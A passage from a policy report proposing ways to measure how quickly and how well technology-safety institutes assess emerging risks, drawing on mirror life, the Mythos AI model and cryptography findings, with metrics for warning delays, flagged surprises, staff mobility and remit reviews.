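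A reviewer can apply the same test to the allowance suggested earlier, £1 million a year for first looks at unfamiliar technologies. An AI institute with that allowance could have looked at mirror life in early 2025, since the subject was new and potentially catastrophic. This would have duplicated the roundtable in Britain, but it would have been useful in the United States, because NIH had not assigned NExTRAC to the subject and the National Academies' workshop was still months away. Its findings might even have reached officials before the British summary did. The institute would have been much less likely to choose the subject before the *Science* article, because people had taken so little notice of the 1992 warning.

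The allowance would have made no difference to Mythos, and hardly any to the cryptography findings. Public testers would have needed expert mathematicians, a lot of computing power and early access to the unreleased models to find the weaknesses first. The duty suggested earlier, to send important findings to every agency with power to act, would have helped more. CISA could then have received a warning about Mythos in its first week, even without access to the model.

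### Measures a reviewer can use

Measuring the **months from warning to assessment** requires a written rule for choosing the start date. The British assessment of mirror life took six months counting from December 2024, and more than 32 years counting from 1992. Starting from the first warning that gives a specific mechanism and harm seems fair, but either choice is defensible if the reviewer applies the same rule to every case. Outsiders cannot calculate the delay in the cryptography case, so when findings are secret, an auditor with security clearance should check the dates and publish only the delay.

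The reviewer should separately measure the time between the assessment and a decision by someone with authority. Otherwise an institute could look excellent on Mythos while the agencies it served were still asking for access. The reviewer should also reread a few assessments a year later, since staff under pressure to be quick can publish very little and treat the work as complete.

**Share of surprises flagged beforehand.** The Government Office for Science, writing for techUK, defines a technology surprise as "a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology". An institute should not decide for itself what counts as a surprise, because it will tend to remember the ones it predicted. A national audit office could draw up the list each year, perhaps from the technologies that made ministers or regulators call an unscheduled meeting. Mythos would have qualified because of the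 bankers' meeting about it. An institute gets credit only if it had named the ability or harm in a dated document at least six months earlier.

The percentage will mean very little at first. An institute that flags two of three surprises scores 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. If it flags 12 of 18, the interval narrows to between 41 and 87 per cent, but at three surprises a year, reaching 18 takes six years. Until then, reviewers will learn more from examining each miss. They should also count false alarms, or an institute could get a perfect score by warning about everything.

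**Staff who can move within 30 days.** A list on paper will overstate how many staff can move, so the reviewer should test it with an unannounced exercise. Suppose an institute says it can move 20 people to a new subject, and the reviewer calls them about an invented assignment on mirror biology. Six lack the necessary clearance, five are testing a model that comes out next week, and three have no relevant skills, leaving six who can move. If each costs £100,000 a year, lending all six for three months would cost £150,000, which would fit within the allowance for first looks.

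Thirty days is quick enough for something like mirror life. It would have been far too slow for Mythos, where the British testers published in six days, or for the cryptography findings, where the public waited three days for the companies' explanation. For fast-moving fields such as hacking, a reviewer should count only people who already work in the field and have the access they need.

**A safety institution should have a fixed date for reviewing its remit.** For a body that works on AI, a review every two years would be reasonable, with an earlier one if a serious danger turns up that no agency covers. Without a date, ministers will probably review the remit only after a scandal, when they want to widen it, or during a budget crisis, when they want to cut it. The review date should not also be an expiry date, because every renewal, like that of NExTRAC's charter, gives officials a chance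 to close the body.

The institute can prepare for each review by logging every subject it turns away and checking later which body, if any, took it on. Such a log at NIH might have had an entry for mirror life in 2025. The reviewer could then have asked why the committee for emerging biotechnology was not working on it, while that committee still existed and could be assigned the work.
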